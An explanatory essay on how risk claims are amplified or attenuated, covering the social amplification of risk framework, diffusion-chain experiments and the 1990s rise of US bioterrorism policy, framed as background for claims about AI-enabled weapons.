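# How claims about AI-enabled weapons are amplified or attenuated on their way into policy

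## What does it mean for a risk claim to be amplified or attenuated?

Warnings that artificial intelligence could help people make biological, chemical or cyber weapons usually begin with researchers. These warnings reach legislators through companies, campaign groups, journalists and officials, any of whom may alter a warning before passing it on. Scholars of risk have studied such alterations, under the name "social amplification of risk", since the 1980s, mostly in disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and disease. Amplification makes a warning stronger, more certain, more urgent or more widely heard, and attenuation does the reverse.

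In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) use the case of ethylene dibromide, a chemical for fumigating soil and grain, to show that filtering can begin inside the expert assessment, before journalists or campaigners are involved. When the US Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical's dangers in 1984, it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were a significant source of human exposure. But the public was then worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

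A risk claim is a statement that some harm is possible or likely, together with its evidence, conditions and stated uncertainty. Hedges are the parts that limit the claim, such as a probability, a time frame, a condition ("if the user already has laboratory training") or an admission that the evidence is mixed. They are easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them.

### The 1988 framework

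Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm. By that definition, a certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives are the same risk. Most people see them differently, because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and whether it could turn into a catastrophe. Partly for this reason, some hazards that experts rate as minor set off large public reactions, while others that experts rate as serious cause little public concern. By the 1980s, psychologists, anthropologists and researchers studying technological controversies each had an explanation, and they tended to treat one another's explanations as rivals. Kasperson and seven co-authors wanted a single framework that could include all of these explanations.

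They took the central metaphor from communications theory. A source sends out a cluster of signals, which together form a message. A transmitter decodes the message, strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds a few, deletes a few, and sends a new cluster on to the next transmitter or to the final receiver. Each transmitter is thus also a new source, and it can change the message twice, once in understanding it and once in rewriting it. (In communications theory "amplification" covers weakening as well as strengthening. Keeping the two words apart is less confusing.)

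A message in this scheme carries four kinds of meaning. In the paper's example of air pollution, the factual part is that a plant emits so many milligrams of a pollutant a day, and that the Environmental Protection Agency measured it. The inferential part is the conclusion that the emission seriously threatens health. The value-related part is a judgement against some standard, for instance that the emission exceeds the allowable level. The symbolic part is any attached images, such as "big business" or "the military-industrial complex". The four can change independently, so a speaker can repeat the measurement exactly and still turn a modest inference into an alarming one.

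Kasperson and colleagues draw several observations from earlier communication research. People tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. A long account of how someone reached a conclusion may distract listeners from its assumptions. An appeal to a cherished value makes listeners more tolerant of weak evidence. A prestigious source can make up for trivial facts, at least in the short run. For example, an audience may listen to a group of Nobel laureates but doubt a press release from the nuclear industry. Kasperson and colleagues also suspect that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful single way to change a message, though they do not measure this.

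The paper calls the people and groups that transmit a risk claim "stations" and lists seven: the scientist who makes and communicates the assessment, the institution that manages the risk, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders within social groups, personal networks, and public agencies. Every recipient also acts as a station. The signatories of an open letter, such as the 2026 letter on DNA screening, fit the description as well as newspapers do.

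What happens inside a station? Kasperson and colleagues hypothesise seven steps. Take, for illustration, a legislative aide with a report on a new hazard. The aide

1. filters the incoming signals, since nobody processes more than a fraction of them;
2. decodes whatever got through;
3. draws inferences, often with the help of mental shortcuts;
4. attaches social values to the information, to see what it implies for policy;
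5. talks with colleagues and peers, who help to interpret the signals and confirm them;
6. forms an intention to tolerate the risk, or to act against it or against whoever manages it;
7. acts, alone or with others, to accept, ignore, tolerate or change the risk.

The paper does not test this sequence, and its authors called the whole scheme "fledgling".

The framework divides the process into two stages, the transfer of information and society's response. In the first stage, the effect of coverage depends on its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it carries. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is accurate and balanced, and public disputes between experts tend to raise concern further when people already fear the hazard. In the second stage, people interpret what they have heard. Political groups adopt the risk as an issue, places and technologies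 acquire a stigma, and people judge an event by what it suggests about future danger. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a laboratory working with recombinant DNA, may therefore cause much more public disturbance than a train wreck that kills many people, because people understand trains but take the laboratory accident as a sign that nobody is in control.

The response then has further consequences, which the paper compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The paper judged that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, and it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power. A response can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce.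 After the accident, operators around the world began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. A response can harm bystanders too. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

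The effects of amplifying a risk claim may outlast the media coverage that caused them. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study of genetically modified food in which perceived risk rose with media coverage and subsided as coverage faded. People's opinion of the benefits also fell, but it stayed low for at least a year after the first reports.

The paper's example of attenuation is indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The hazard was well documented and significant, but the public took little interest in it. Kasperson and colleagues put it in the same group as smoking and driving without a seat belt. They do not regard attenuation as simply a mistake, since nobody could get through a day if they attended to every hazard. But it can leave people without protection they need, and it is harder to notice than amplification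 because a neglected risk gets no news coverage to study.

### Passing a warning down a line of people

For decades researchers mostly used the framework to describe controversies after the fact. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, instead built 15 chains of stations in a laboratory, each with about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute, and then discussed it with a second participant, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers transcribed all the conversations, which had no time limit, and identified 61 units of information.

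Most of the information was lost. In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units, of which 13 reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new units, two of which lasted. The chains' messages also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's at the start, and 87% were missing by the tenth position. One chain's message had come to focus on breast-feeding and another's on protests by Greenpeace.

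The tone lasted better than the facts did, and it darkened. Negative statements about triclosan disappeared more slowly than positive ones: on the curves that the researchers fitted, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones were left by the tenth position. Speakers tilted the message towards their own opinion, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe that movement with a simple rule:

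*new perceived risk = old perceived risk + s × (tone of message − old perceived risk)*

Perceived risk runs from 0 to 1. The tone is the share of negative statements among the negative and positive ones, and *s* is the weight a listener gives to the message. In the experiment, *s* was about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.53, and then briefs the next person with that higher perception of risk.

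This creates a feedback loop, which the researchers simulated over longer chains. In a chain of like-minded people, the message soon came to match what the group already thought, whatever its original content. After 50 handovers, the tone was usually extreme in one direction or the other. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could shift in either direction by chance. The model has no built-in bias towards alarm. A complacent group would turn the same message into reassurance, so a single mechanism can produce both amplification and attenuation.

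Some of the darkening in the real chains may have come from the articles rather than the participants. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on triclosan with 146 people, found that 36% of the statements in its reading material were negative, 9% were positive and the rest were neutral. If the 2015 articles had a similar mix, those chains started with material that was far more negative than positive. In the follow-up, stress also did not simply increase alarm. The articles raised worry by 11 points on a 100-point scale among participants who had just done a stressful public-speaking task, compared with 23 points among the others. The stressed participants also wrote less negative messages.

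Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, dealt with the problem of the starting point by balancing the opening articles, which contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements per topic. Their 154 participants formed 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, and each person wrote a message for the next. The researchers chose nuclear energy because people dread it, seeing its dangers as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. People would surely dread weapons of mass destruction in the same way.

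Messages about nuclear energy grew more negative as they were passed along, even from a balanced start. Across the chains, negative statements made up 74% of the nuclear messages and 65% of those about food additives. The direct test found no significant difference in how fast negativity rose for the two topics (p = 0.62), so the results do not quite establish Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that it rises faster for dreaded topics. It is safer to conclude that messages about the dreaded topic were more negative overall, and that the increase along the chain was clear for nuclear energy but too small to detect for food additives.

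The researchers also tested a remedy by splitting each chain in two at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person saw only the previous message, and in the other they also received the original balanced articles. The distortion rate was 20% with the articles and 61% without them, and the writers who had the articles added many more new statements. In the nuclear chains, however, the tone in the branch with the articles was still significantly more negative than at the first position, and the researchers could not distinguish it from the tone in the branch without them.

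That last comparison, based on seven chains, detected no effect. Fresh information may do nothing for the tone, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. Giving people the original evidence improved their facts but did not restore the original message. Participants who already knew something about the topic changed their opinions less, which suggests that it is better to learn the evidence before hearing the alarming summary.

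Bad news apparently does not always travel best. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a game in which players could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal when a disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* adds that this depended on experience. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. Those players had to decide whether to act on an immediate danger, whereas the readers of articles about triclosan only had to talk. This difference may well explain the opposite results, and it gives some reason to expect that people will pass on a warning more readily when they do not have to act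 on it.

None of these participants was a journalist, a lobbyist or a congressional aide. Professionals can check the original document and have reputations to protect, which should make them more accurate than students, though their deadlines and interests may offset this. The experiments show that a message can lose its facts and keep its tone even when nobody is trying to mislead. They do not measure how large the effect is in a legislature.

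### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk amplified seems to require a correct level that people have overshot, but the framework doesn't provide one. Kasperson and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They treat the public response as part of the risk, because the response causes real harm. They even describe amplification as a way for society to correct technical assessments that are too narrow.

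In their examples, however, they use expert judgement as the standard, though they have just declined to include one in their theory. They count radon as attenuated because experts considered it serious and the public did not. They count Three Mile Island as amplified because the reaction was so large relative to the expected deaths.

The sociologists Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this difficulty in the year the paper appeared. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) sets out the consequences. Experts often disagree, and sometimes they are wrong rather than the public, but a risk manager who believes in amplification may still conclude that the job is to correct the public's mistake. *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 essay from the James Hutton Institute, says more bluntly that the framework has no scale or benchmark, so "too much" attention is only somebody's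 opinion. The essay adds that users of the framework switch between two meanings of amplification, a risk that gets more attention and a risk that becomes more dangerous.

Researchers still complain that they have no plain criteria for deciding when amplification has happened, as Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) note in *Media amplification under the floodlight*. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) insist that theirs is a framework and not a theory, and report the criticism that it can't be tested. They also describe a study of the US opioid crisis that found the framework useful for organising the history but not for judging whether society's response had been appropriate.

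*Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012) treats amplification as something people say about one another when they try to explain why they disagree, rather than as a property of the message. Busby and Duckett observe that people were doing this long before the framework existed, with clichés such as "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering". Interviews about outbreaks of animal disease in Britain, which Busby and Onggo draw on, support this. Some informants thought the media exaggerated bird flu for the sake of sensation, while others, particularly virologists, thought the media played it down out of ignorance. The researchers had expected lay people to correct their first impressions against official statements, but found no sign of this. Each group kept its own view and explained the other groups' views as distortions.

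This is a good account of how people argue about risk, and it will often apply to arguments about AI. But as a general definition, it leaves out cases where a claim has verifiably become stronger. Suppose a study reports that a danger is possible under specific conditions, and a speech citing the study describes the danger as certain and omits the conditions. Anyone can compare the two texts and see that the speech makes the stronger claim. This comparison doesn't require a view on how large the danger really is, and it is more than an accusation by one camp against another.

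### Measuring change from one version to the next

To tell whether a claim has been amplified or attenuated, we compare each version with the one its author drew on. For example, we would compare a newspaper article with the company report it was based on, and a senator's statement with the newspaper article the senator relied on. A version amplifies the claim if it is stronger, more certain, more urgent or more widely heard than its source, and attenuates it if it is weaker, less urgent or less widely heard. Whether the claim is accurate is a separate question that requires evidence about the world.

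In an invented example, a researcher writes that an AI system "may help people with relevant training plan some steps of a dangerous experiment, on the evidence of one small trial". A summary says that the system helps people plan dangerous experiments. A speech says that anyone with a laptop can now do it. The summary drops the "may", the training and the size of the trial. The speech changes who can act and how much they can do. Both amplify the original claim, and would still count as amplifications if a better trial later proved the speech right. A false claim repeated word for word at every stage has been neither amplified nor attenuated.

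A real example comes from risk research. Moussaïd and colleagues studied strangers talking face to face in a room. When Kasperson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, they presented the experiment as an explanation of how social media distorts accounts of risk. That claim is wider than the one in the source because it drops the condition that people were talking face to face. It could still be true of social media, but the experiment did not test it there.

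The rule is harder to apply in some cases. A campaigner who reads ten studies and accurately quotes only the most frightening one has amplified the evidence as a whole, so the quote has to be compared with all ten studies. If a later version of a claim is stronger because new evidence has arrived, that evidence counts as part of the source. Some claims have no traceable source. A claim can also fade without anyone rewording it. Bryce and colleagues studied 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 and found that coverage of COVID-19 crowded out news of other risks.

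### Terms for judging the claims themselves

We need to know what kind of claim about weapons is being made before we can judge whether it is accurate. A few terms are enough to make most of the necessary distinctions.

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. If 60% of people with an AI system finish a task and 55% of people with a search engine do, the uplift is five percentage points. Readers who see only the 60% may be alarmed, but they cannot tell how much the AI system helped.

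A threat assessment is a judgement of who intends an attack and is able to carry it out. A vulnerability assessment is a judgement of how much damage an attack would do. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference became central to arguments over the US bioterrorism scare of the 1990s. Planners can learn a great deal about hospitals and vaccine stocks from an exercise in which a simulated attack kills a million people, but they can't learn from it whether anyone is planning such an attack or could manage one.

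Calibration is the match between the probabilities that forecasters state and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen. A single event rarely shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and they need to be precise enough to score, unlike "a serious possibility".

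A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If a country has had two attacks in fifty years, the starting estimate is about 4% a year, which a forecaster then adjusts for whatever has changed, including new technology. The base rate depends on which events are counted. It is much lower if forecasters count only biological attacks that killed many people than if they count every attempt to use a biological agent, so two honest forecasters can start with very different estimates before either has considered AI.

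## How did bioterrorism become a leading policy concern in the 1990s?

In fiscal year 1996, the US Department of Health and Human Services had about $7 million to prepare for all kinds of terrorism. For fiscal year 2000, Congress gave the department $278 million for bioterrorism alone. No one in the United States had died in a bioterrorist attack between those years or earlier in the century.

*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) reconstructs how this happened from government documents, memoirs, press archives and interviews with nine people who took part. Wright is openly critical of the policy and sides with the sceptics of the time, but transcripts survive for several of the main events, so readers can check parts of the account against what people said.

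### Warnings that went nowhere

By 1990, a few well-placed people were warning that terrorists or hostile states might attack American civilians with germs. The most influential was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who advised the Pentagon. He raised the danger with the national security adviser in 1990, and in a 1993 study for the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, he wrote that no agency had done "any serious planning" for an attack on American cities. In November 1993 Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, staged an exercise simulating an anthrax attack on a subway and concluded that civilian defences were "woefully inadequate". Richard Danzig, the undersecretary of the navy, organised Pentagon briefings on bioterrorism.

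None of them gained much support. Senior Pentagon officials considered the danger hypothetical. Most terrorism specialists shared the view of Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead".

Meanwhile, officials were learning more about governments' biological weapons programmes. In the early 1990s, details emerged of a huge, illegal Soviet programme, hidden partly behind civilian laboratories. In 1995, Iraq admitted to a much smaller programme after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan and described it to the CIA, British intelligence and United Nations inspectors. Kamel also supported Iraq's claim to have destroyed its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but the public did not learn that until 2003, more than seven years after the alarming part of his account began to circulate.

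The Soviet and Iraqi programmes belonged to states, with state budgets and laboratories. Officials came to connect them to terrorism because of a chemical attack. On 20 March 1995, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. Investigators then found that the cult had also tried and failed to use anthrax. Paul Pillar, a senior counterterrorism analyst at the CIA, told Wright that the administration's interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned after the attack".

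A month after the Tokyo attack, American extremists killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with an ordinary bomb. In June 1995, Clinton nonetheless issued a secret counterterrorism directive with a clause declaring that the government had no higher priority than dealing with nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism. Richard Clarke, who handled terrorism on the National Security Council staff, had written the clause. Clarke recalled that nobody objected, though some colleagues found the wording "odd" because terrorists had mostly used bombs and guns.

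### "Not if but when"

In July 1995, Young gathered about 400 officials to discuss what the Tokyo attack meant. One speaker, Bill Patrick, had led product development in the US biological weapons programme before President Nixon closed it in 1969. Patrick told them he had concluded that it was "not if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where".

Others in government soon repeated Patrick's claim. In March 1996, the staff of a Senate subcommittee extended it to nuclear and chemical weapons and applied it to the United States, writing of a terrorist attack there that "It is not a matter of 'if' but rather 'when'". In February 1998, Michael Osterholm of the Minnesota health department repeated the formula on national television. Later that year James Hughes, a director at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Congress that "many experts" now believed it.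 Within about three years, one consultant's conclusion was being presented as the view of many experts, and many probably did hold it by then. But none of these versions came with a probability or a date, so no event could count against them.

Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who were already worried about weapons leaking out of the former Soviet Union, held hearings on Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 and 1996. Their investigators consulted Patrick and Lederberg, but neither testified. The investigators decided Patrick was "too scary for the American people", and Lederberg declined because he did not want to frighten the public. Leaving Patrick out made the hearings less alarming, but the Senate staff then repeated his most alarming line in their written statement.

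Nunn had asked the staff to assess how well the government could respond to an attack, rather than how likely one was, so they assumed the threat. In their statement, they cited the Aum Shinrikyo cult as proof that the danger had arrived. One witness, the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg, did address the threat, pointing out that the cult had failed to make an effective biological weapon despite having almost unlimited money, which suggested that small groups would find it very hard.

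Congress was not yet convinced. "We could hardly get a dime for domestic preparedness," Nunn's aide John Sopko recalled. In 1996, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici amendment, which authorised $42.6 million: $16.4 million for training local emergency workers, $6.6 million for local medical teams, and $9.8 million each for a military rapid-response team and a programme of test exercises. The sums were small, but the amendment wrote into law the idea that cities should train for terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

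### Where the numbers came from

People who wanted to show how bad an attack could be often cited the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The office, which advised Congress on science, estimated that an aircraft releasing 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington could kill between one and three million people. The estimate assumed a highly efficient release on a clear, calm night. The office's comparison of biological weapons with nuclear ones also assumed efficient delivery, the right weather, and people with no protection. The foreword mentions "subnational groups", but Wright notes that the report deals almost entirely with states.

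Later writers changed the estimate in several ways. Jeffrey Simon, a terrorism analyst, cited the report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 1997 to support a warning about a "new age of terrorism" with hundreds of thousands or even millions of casualties. Simon kept the scale of the harm but changed the attacker from a state to a terrorist group. That is a large change, because a cult might not manage the efficient release that a government programme might achieve.

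Other writers dropped the conditions. According to the reference article *Anthrax Biological Weapons*, the office found that the release "would cause" one to three million deaths. The article doesn't mention the weather or the efficiency of the release. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* puts the quantity at 250 pounds, about 30 pounds more than the original, and compares the deaths with those from a hydrogen bomb. Wilson's *Biological Terrorism* is more careful, giving a range of 130,000 to 3 million deaths and adding that the probability of such an attack is debatable. The bottom of that range is about an eighth of the lowest figure for a clear, calm night, so a reader who sees only the one-to-three-million version cannot tell how much the result depends on conditions.

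In the best-known cost estimate, from 1997, Arnold Kaufmann and colleagues at the CDC modelled the release of three germs over the suburb of a large city. For every 100,000 people exposed, they put the economic loss at about $478 million for brucellosis, a disease that seldom kills, and about $26 billion for anthrax. They estimated what an attack would cost if it happened, and argued that preparing for one was worthwhile as a form of insurance.

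The Heritage Foundation later quoted the whole range, from $478 million to $26 billion, as the cost of an anthrax attack. This mistake weakens the claim about anthrax rather than exaggerating it, because the low figure is for brucellosis. The foundation also changed people "exposed" to people "affected".

### The bag of sugar

William Cohen, the defense secretary, gave the public a much simpler picture. On 16 November 1997, he appeared on the ABC programme *This Week*, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Cohen wanted to prepare viewers for the news that the Pentagon would vaccinate American troops in case Iraq attacked them, but his example described an attack on civilians in the United States.

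Wright judges that Cohen "wildly over-estimated" the deaths even for the most favourable conditions, and simple arithmetic supports this. If we scale down the Office of Technology Assessment's clear-night estimate in proportion, five pounds of anthrax would kill roughly 23,000 to 68,000 people. Cohen's figure, half the population of Washington, was more than 250,000. Deaths would not scale exactly with quantity, but his figure is still several times higher than an estimate that already assumed nearly everything would go right for the attacker. Cohen also left out how hard anthrax is to produce and spread.

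Lederberg, who had done more than anyone to put the subject on the agenda, objected to the performance because he thought exaggerating the power of these weapons could backfire and even inspire terrorists to seek them. He wanted officials to be very worried and spend heavily while the public stayed calm, a position that was consistent but difficult to maintain.

### The president reads a novel

In the same month, the journalist Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a deranged scientist attacks New York with a genetically engineered virus. At a private gathering in late December, Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could combine viruses in this way. Venter said they could and recommended the book. Clinton read it and asked officials for their opinions. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the scenario was "theoretically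 plausible".

Some virologists disagreed. In MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), C. J. Peters of the CDC, a leading authority on dangerous viruses, said of the fictional virus, "No way in hell it would work." Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who had studied viruses for half a century, thought the same.

The research behind Preston's novel was part of what persuaded Clinton. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad of the New York Times* (1999), Clinton singles out Preston's account of where the material came from, and says that the sources "seemed fairly credible to me". According to Wright, Danzig had helped Preston gain access within the government and made literary suggestions, and Patrick and Young had also advised him. Danzig was a member of Clinton's administration, and Young had been one until 1996. The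 president was therefore hearing his officials' fears again from a novelist, whose use of expert sources made them more convincing.

The secret directive and the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici amendment both came before the thriller, so it probably did not make American policy, despite *MIT Technology Review*'s suggestion that it did. Clarke remembered Clinton talking "incessantly" in 1995 about terrorists using a weapon of mass destruction on an American city, and Clinton told the two *New York Times* reporters that he had been asking officials to think about the problem for six years. The novel more likely narrowed a general worry about weapons of mass destruction to engineered germs and gave Clinton a story he could pass on to others.

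### An exercise and a roundtable

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme who had defected in 1992, first spoke to the public on ABC on 25 February 1998. He said that the Soviet weapons could have killed everyone on Earth several times over. In the same broadcast Larry Wayne Harris, who had once obtained plague bacteria under false pretences, claimed to know of armed groups with biological weapons in the United States. Viewers therefore heard a crank's boasts alongside testimony from a man with direct knowledge of a state programme.

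Clarke still thought most departments were not taking bioterrorism seriously. His superior, the national security adviser Sandy Berger, told him to frighten the Cabinet members as much as he had frightened Berger. In March, Clarke put about forty senior officials through a secret exercise in which an engineered virus spread across California and the Southwest. William Haseltine, the head of a genetics company, had supplied the idea for the virus. Clarke asked each department what it would do, and few had good answers. Nobody asked whether anyone could make such a virus or whether terrorists could get it.

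The expert roundtable followed on 10 April. The USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998) has the list of participants. Clinton brought Cohen, Berger, Attorney General Janet Reno, Health Secretary Donna Shalala, CIA director George Tenet and seven other officials. The seven outside experts were:

- Lederberg
- Young, who had left the government by then
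- Venter, who ran the Institute for Genomic Research
- Thomas Monath, vice president of the vaccine company OraVax
- Lucille Shapiro, a geneticist at Stanford
- Jerome Hauer, New York City's head of emergency management
- Barbara Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists, who campaigned for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons

Young moderated the session, according to a photo caption in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), and Cohen and Reno stayed for only part of it. The outside experts knew about genes, vaccines, emergencies and treaties, but none specialized in terrorist groups. Clarke had asked Lederberg, Young and Venter, among others, to help choose the experts, so, unsurprisingly, nearly all of them agreed.

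The experts could speak with authority about what a germ might do to a city, but they had no special knowledge of who might release one. Clinton asked them whether the fears in the novel were plausible, and they assured him that they were. Hauer warned that New York was unprepared, Monath that the country lacked vaccines, and Shapiro that engineered germs would bring new dangers. Rosenberg argued for strengthening the treaty, but this had little effect on what followed, even though the White House had announced treaty inspections as a topic for the meeting.

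Mike McCurry, the press secretary, played down the meeting in that day's White House (1998) briefing, telling reporters that it was not a decision-making meeting and that he did not want to suggest it had produced "any specific plan". The experts soon wrote a plan in a follow-up report. Young's draft proposed spending about $100 million a year on civilian defence. Lederberg, a respected member of the group, insisted on at least five times as much, and the others gave way, although the estimated danger had not changed. The final version asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics.

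On 22 May, six weeks after the roundtable, Clinton announced a plan for a civilian stockpile and new counterterrorism directives, one of which made Clarke the national coordinator for counterterrorism. In June, Clinton asked Congress to add about $300 million to the 1999 budget for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, including $51 million for the stockpile. This was a good deal less than the experts had wanted.

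### Congress in 1998

Senators held several hearings on the subject that spring. Reno testified on 22 April, twelve days after the roundtable, and told senators that she did not think the country had a significant stockpile of vaccines and medicines, as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. The Senate intelligence committee's hearings in March and April included a more unusual witness, Preston, who appeared alongside an army scientist, a vice president of the Lockheed Corporation and the weapons analyst Seth Carus. Carus acknowledged that there was no public evidence that any state had ever given terrorists a biological weapon, but added that hostile states might be inclined to do so. Preston had by then in effect advised the president too, through his novel, on a subject he had learned about partly from government officials.

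Another of Preston's books, *The Hot Zone*, came up at the start of a Senate hearing on 2 June. Senator Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina began, "I am not a scientist but I am a pretty good reader", and explained that the book had set him thinking about the day's topic (U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Preparedness for Epidemics and Bioterrorism*, 1998). It is a non-fiction account of an Ebola outbreak among laboratory monkeys in Virginia in 1989. No terrorist was involved, and none of the four animal handlers who showed signs of infection became ill.

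Faircloth then said that "people are using germs and chemicals to try to hurt other people" in the United States, and mentioned a recent incident in his home state. A few minutes later the first witness, the fire chief of Charlotte, described what was evidently the same incident. A man had walked into the county courthouse in February and said he had a bomb containing a dangerous chemical. The bomb was real, but technicians established that it contained no chemical or biological agent. Faircloth had therefore cited a false chemical threat as an example of actual use. The chief nonetheless called the incident "a wake-up call".

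Some of the testimony at the hearing was exaggerated, but it also described real weaknesses that would matter in any epidemic. Faircloth reported that fewer than 40% of health departments could connect online to the CDC or to their state health department, and that about 20% still had rotary telephones. Osterholm, speaking for the American Society for Microbiology, argued that all of the new capacity would be useful even if no attack ever came. This was probably the best argument for the spending, and it did not depend on bioterrorism being likely. It also made it easier for Congress to avoid the question of how likely an attack was.

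One official body kept raising that question. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1997 that intelligence agencies still thought terrorists less likely to use chemical or biological materials than conventional weapons. It also found that the government had not based its spending on a sound assessment of the threat. The auditors repeated the criticism in 1999, when the budget was already rising steeply. Wright collected these figures for the health department:

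| Fiscal year | Funds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about $7 million | all counterterrorism |
| 1997 | about $14 million | all counterterrorism |
| 1998 | $15.9 million | bioterrorism |
| 1999 | $173.1 million | bioterrorism |
| 2000 | $278 million | bioterrorism |

The numbers are not exact. The auditors warned that agencies counted such spending in different ways, and Shalala herself put the 1999 figure at $158 million. But spending clearly jumped in 1999, after the roundtable and the hearings. For 2000, Congress gave the department more than the administration had asked for, though the $278 million was still only about 3% of the government's total counterterrorism spending of $8.4 billion.

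### January 1999

Clinton sought to build support for the 2000 budget with the interview in the *New York Times* and a speech the next day, 22 January, at the National Academy of Sciences. In the interview, he thanked the reporters for their "exceedingly valuable" stories and said he wanted to raise awareness without causing panic. Asked how worried people should be, he said they probably shouldn't worry much about an attack on an American city in the very near term. But he thought it "highly likely" that within a few years some group would attempt "the use or the threat" of a chemical or biological attack.

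The words "or the threat" make this a much weaker prediction than it sounds. Clinton had mentioned that California had seen more than a dozen false anthrax alarms in the previous month, and a serious hoax would arguably have fulfilled the prediction. He also said he would be delighted if critics could call him "a kook" in twenty years because nothing had happened, since that would be due in good part to his administration's efforts. On that reasoning, he could claim to have been right whether or not an attack occurred.

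In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) joked, with Lederberg beside him, that the roundtable had given him "experts to cite for my concern", so that people no longer thought he was reading "too many novels late at night". The joke fits the recollection of Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, that Clinton had probably made up his mind before the meeting. The experts' main contribution may have been to make the president's existing belief respectable. In the same speech, Clinton asked for $10 billion to address terrorism, including nearly $1.4 billion for protection against chemical and biological attacks, and warned people not to expect everything they read in a novel to happen within 24 hours.

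Clarke was more careful still when he met the press later that morning. The White House's *Press Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno, Secretary of H.H.S. Donna Shalala* (1999) records him saying that the government knew of no imminent attack, but that such attacks were "growing increasingly likely". This hedge was honest about the present, though "increasingly likely" could describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Reporters pressed him for something stronger. One asked about a weapon that would harm Westerners and spare Arabs, which Clarke dismissed as an old wives' tale. Others asked repeatedly about missiles with germ warheads, and he repeated that no intelligence pointed to any such threat. But a reporter also asked whether the programme was just throwing money away.

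Press coverage was just as mixed. An approving *New York Times* editorial kept the hedge, writing of "what could become a major problem". When Cohen held up his bag of sugar in 1997, an Australian newspaper ran the mocking headline "Defense Chief Conjures Biological Apocalypse", and in 1999 *The Independent* in London described "A Deadly Cloud of Paranoia" over the United States. The clearest amplification came from *The Scientist*, a science magazine whose editorial board Lederberg chaired. Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*, a report on a symposium in February 1999, answered the question of whether an attack could occur with "absolutely" and added that the chances were "pretty good". Within a month of Clarke's briefing, the claim that an attack was becoming more likely had turned into a claim that one was likely.

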